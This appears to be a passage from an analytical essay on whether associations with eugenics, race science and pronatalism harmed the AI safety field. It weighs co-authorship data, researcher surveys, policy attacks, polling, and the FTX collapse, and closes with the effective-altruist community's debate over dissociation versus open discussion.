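The four authors mention enhancement once. They wrote that they were not surprised by such a letter from a longtermist organisation, because the Future of Life Institute was broadly aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. Gebru was already developing the argument about TESCREAL with Émile Torres, so this was more than a casual insult. But their main objection was that companies should answer for present harms and that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, which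 does not depend on the remark about enhancement.

The institute had also damaged its own standing that winter, when Swedish journalists revealed that it had sent a letter of intent for a $100,000 grant to a foundation connected with a far-right newspaper. The institute said it had dropped the grant after looking into the foundation and had paid no money. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science*, an essay on the EA Forum, lists the episode with Bostrom's email and Manifest. All three concern racism or links to racists rather than choosing embryos or raising birth rates.

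In a 2025 paper, *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They analysed 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within one community, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two. If a few of the researchers who provide those links left, the two fields would have much less contact.

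That is a real division, but its size depends on how many people each side has. If researchers chose their co-authors at random and the two communities were equal in size, half of all collaborations would be internal. If one community supplied 80 percent of the researchers, chance alone would make

0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent

of them internal. People also work with colleagues who share their methods, and a specialist in the mathematics of neural networks has little reason to write a paper with a sociologist of labour. Roytburg and Miller measured who worked with whom, not why, so their results can't show that a reputation for eugenics keeps anyone away.

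Opinion among AI researchers in general is easier to track. Katja Grace, one of the speakers at Manifest, has led several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The share who thought the field should prioritize safety research more was 49 percent in 2016, 69 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in late 2023. Support had not fallen in the last survey, which came after FTX's collapse, Bostrom's email and the reply to the pause letter, although respondents may have approved of safety research while disliking some of the people associated with it.

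### What opponents say in policy fights

If politicians and lobbyists thought that eugenics was a damaging charge, they could be expected to use it when they attack safety groups or their proposals. Seven prominent attacks from 2023 to 2025 suggest that they prefer other arguments:

| Date | Critic | Target | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors | The pause letter | Exaggerated fears; neglect of present harms; a longtermist vision that includes enhanced posthumans |
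| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, in an essay | People who warn of AI risk | Exaggerated fears; some want rules that protect their own companies |
| October 2023 | Politico | Congressional staff paid through an Open Philanthropy grantee | Influence of a billionaire with ties to AI companies |
| 2024 | Technology companies and investors | SB 1047, a California safety bill | Exaggerated fears; harm to start-ups and open research |
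| February 2025 | US Vice President JD Vance, in Paris | Advocates of AI safety rules | Exaggerated fears; rules that favour established companies |
| October 2025 | David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser | Anthropic | Exaggerated fears; an attempt to capture the regulators |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group | Alex Bores, a New York legislator | Harm to jobs and innovation |

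Exaggerated fears appear in five of the seven cases, the financial interests of companies or donors in four, human enhancement in one, and birth rates in none. The seven are well known, but they are not a full count of hearings, lobbying papers and articles, so they may miss less prominent uses of the eugenics charge. The one example involving human enhancement also comes from academics. Lobbyists for the AI industry would find it awkward to accuse others of eugenics, since several of the industry's leading investors have put money into embryo companies.

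Pronatalism would be an even stranger charge for the US government to make against AI safety groups. In January 2025 Vance told a rally that he wanted "more babies in the United States of America", and in Paris a few weeks later he dismissed worries about AI safety. Vance shares the Collinses' goal, so he is unlikely to have turned against safety groups because of their supposed ties to the couple.

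The outcomes also fit other explanations better. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, three months after the Guardian's article. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a company was using AI in a risky setting. A year later he signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, which the industry had opposed less strongly. In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. The field's influence over governments has since risen in some places and fallen in others, mostly with elections and the industry's spending.

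### What the public knows

Few members of the public can hold Manifest or the Collinses against AI safety, because few know of the communities involved. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked about 6,100 American adults whether they had heard of the movement. By a lenient standard 6.7 percent had, but only 2.6 percent also gave some sign of knowing what it was. FTX's collapse later that year must have raised awareness, since newspapers around the world described Bankman-Fried as an effective altruist.

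The American public supports much of what safety campaigners want. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI development down, and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation and may have chosen favourable wording, but Pew does not campaign on the issue.

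These polls can't rule out that the association with eugenics did harm. Even if everyone who recognised effective altruism by the stricter standard had changed sides, support for regulation would have moved by less than three points, about the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. Any damage would be among the small number of donors, academics, journalists and possible recruits who know who attended which events, and these are the people a young research field depends on most.

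### Comparison with FTX

FTX hurt the same small audience. Its customers lost access to about $8 billion, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. His Future Fund had promised about $160 million to charitable projects, many of them in AI safety, and some recipients had to return money they had received. In a later Rethink Priorities survey of effective altruists, 31 percent said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

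No one has asked the same question about Manifest, eugenics or pronatalism, so an exact comparison is impossible. But FTX was bigger on every available measure: the money lost, the organisations affected and the number of people who heard about it. It also made the later scandals worse. The Guardian's headline was about Bankman-Fried and his money, and without him a national newspaper might not have been interested in the guests at a forecasting festival.

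Donors can't easily separate the two, either. By 2024 Moskovitz was the only very large donor left for many projects, and he said that FTX's disappearance had made him "quite fixated" on finding others to share the responsibility. If the Future Fund had survived, he might have let it fund Lightcone without much discussion.

### Public dissociation or open discussion

Effective altruists drew opposite lessons from the controversy. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* urged the movement to stop arguing over whether each incident had an innocent explanation and to say plainly that it rejects race science. Huw argued that tolerating scientific racists drives away the kind and ambitious people the movement needs. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that this made racism sound like a recruitment problem, and Huw agreed that he should have said first that the ideas were false and wrong.

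*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* called for more distance between effective altruists and rationalists, and for pressure on rationalists not to give such people a platform. Someone who had lived in New York for more than six years said the two communities were already further apart there, and thought this had made effective altruism more welcoming. Moskovitz said he could not control a community's norms, only "whether I fuel it", and did not ask rationalists to change.

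Habryka rejected the idea that effective altruists could demand anything of rationalists. He thinks people who try to understand AI will sometimes reach conclusions that sound shameful or absurd, and that a donor who punishes them for it will get worse research. He said Good Ventures had a blacklist of methods and associations, and that staff at other organisations were becoming afraid to speak. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and offered to try to reduce it.

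Another defender of open discussion argued in *Why so many racists at Manifest* that Hanania's presence did some good. Hanania tells a mostly right-wing audience that factory farming is cruel and that prediction markets work. To the left, he seems to make far-right ideas respectable, but to the far right he seems to do the same for animal welfare and open borders. But if inviting him drives away the forecaster from the AI think tank, the organisers have still made a choice about who gets heard, even if they decline to exclude anyone.

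One participant proposed separate standards for tickets and invitations. Organisers would admit anyone who behaves well, whatever they believe, but would be more selective about whom they honour with a place on the programme. This would have let Hanania buy a ticket to Manifest without making him a featured speaker. It would not satisfy people who object to his attending at all, or Chen, who thought Hanania had earned the invitation.

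The argument also showed how easily people conflate race science with embryo selection. Chen wrote that he wanted Manifest to have room for people who wished to discuss forecasting, AI, board games or "polygenic screening". A critic paraphrased this as "just let the racists be racists". A third person replied that polygenic screening is not racism, and the critic apologised for missing the distinction.

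AI safety organisations could answer their critics by condemning claims of racial inferiority without condemning embryo selection. This would do them very little harm, since none of the 15 organisations examined earlier depends on people who make such claims. Condemning embryo selection as well would take them outside their own work and set them against Yudkowsky and Soares. But they would have to explain the difference to people who have mostly heard the two mentioned together.
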